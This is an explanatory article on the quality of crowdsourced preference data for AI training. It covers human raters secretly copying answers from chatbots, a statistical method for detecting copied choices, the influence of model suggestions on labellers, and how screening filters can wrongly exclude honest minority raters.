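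Xu and Malkin flagged people who repeatedly copied and pasted text or admitted using AI, but they couldn't confirm who had used AI. Human judges often agreed with these flags, though they missed some flagged people and suspected some who weren't flagged.

The suspected AI users weren't faster than other people, so checking for fast answers, as Pick-a-Pic did, wouldn't have helped identify them. Asking for the shape of a red ball distinguished the groups better, since 80% of suspected AI users described it as a sphere or spherical, while 69% of the others said it was round or a circle.

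Asking people not to use AI may help. None of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked seemed to use it, compared with four of the 50 who weren't asked, but the difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk had mixed results. Xu and Malkin still suspected at least 27.5% of the participants there of using AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

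*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Of these researchers, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. Among those 44, 64% cited an AI-like writing style as a sign, 11% had used automated detectors, and 14% kept the answers and treated them like any others.

These figures all come from tasks with written answers, so they don't show how often raters copy when they choose between samples. Copied choices are also harder to notice than copied writing, because a click leaves no text to examine and the copying can look like agreement. If three of five raters ask the same chatbot, its answer will usually win the majority vote, and the two honest raters may look unreliable.

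### Detecting copied choices

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect choices copied from a language model, even when raters write no text. The organiser asks a language model the same questions, then checks whether raters agree with one another in ways the model's answers don't explain.

For example, suppose the model chooses image A in 100 pairs, while two honest raters both choose B in the same 20 pairs and A in the other 80. The raters agree on every pair. If the organiser instead compares one rater's answer on one pair with the other's answer on a random different pair, the answers match only about 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The 32-percentage-point gap shows that the raters share information the model lacks.

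A rater who copies the model always chooses A. This matches an honest rater's answer 80% of the time, whether the organiser compares answers to the same pair or to different pairs. The gap between the two match rates is zero, so the copier gets no credit for agreeing.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, replacing some of the real raters with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some mostly gave the most common answer. The method scored a real rater above a cheater about 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for older methods. In the worst tenth of the tests, scoring raters by simple agreement with each other tended to put cheaters above real raters, who scored higher 40% of the time or less.

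The method works best when the organiser uses the same model as the cheaters. Some real raters scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had difficult questions or were also cheating.

Openly shown suggestions from a model still influence raters. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 people on subjective labelling tasks. People who saw the suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the model's answers. This significantly changed the mix of labels and made language models look more accurate when tested against those labels.

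A language model can help people judge answers that can be checked. In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues compared new judgments with trusted human labels. On objective comparisons, people working with a language model matched these labels 87% of the time, compared with 81% for people working alone. On subjective comparisons, the rates were 77% with the model and 76% without it.

### What screening costs

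Filters that remove unusual raters can also remove honest people with unusual tastes. Suppose 75 raters prefer photographs, 15 prefer drawings and 10 click at random. When each pair contains a photograph and a drawing, the random clickers agree with the majority about half the time, but the people who prefer drawings almost never do. A filter that removes the raters who agree least with the majority would remove all 15 people who prefer drawings before any of the random clickers.

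In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two sets of opinions in which 15% and 19% of the raters were known spammers. Most of the spammers looked like honest raters, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than answer at random. The filters often removed honest people who disagreed with the majority. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters, because beyond that every filter moved the average answers further from those of the honest raters.

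Filtering for consistency may remove some answers that don't reflect real opinions, but it can also change a dataset considerably. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

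*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method that looks for consistent disagreement between groups before treating unusual answers as spam. In simulations, the method recovered the views of both a majority and a minority, even though the minority supplied a quarter as much data. It became less reliable when few minority raters judged an item, or when the groups disagreed very often or very rarely.

Developers can reduce the risk by saving the answers they filter out, so that others can check whether the filter has excluded a minority. This seems to be rare. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets but found only two that still had the spammers' answers and enough ratings per question to test the filters.
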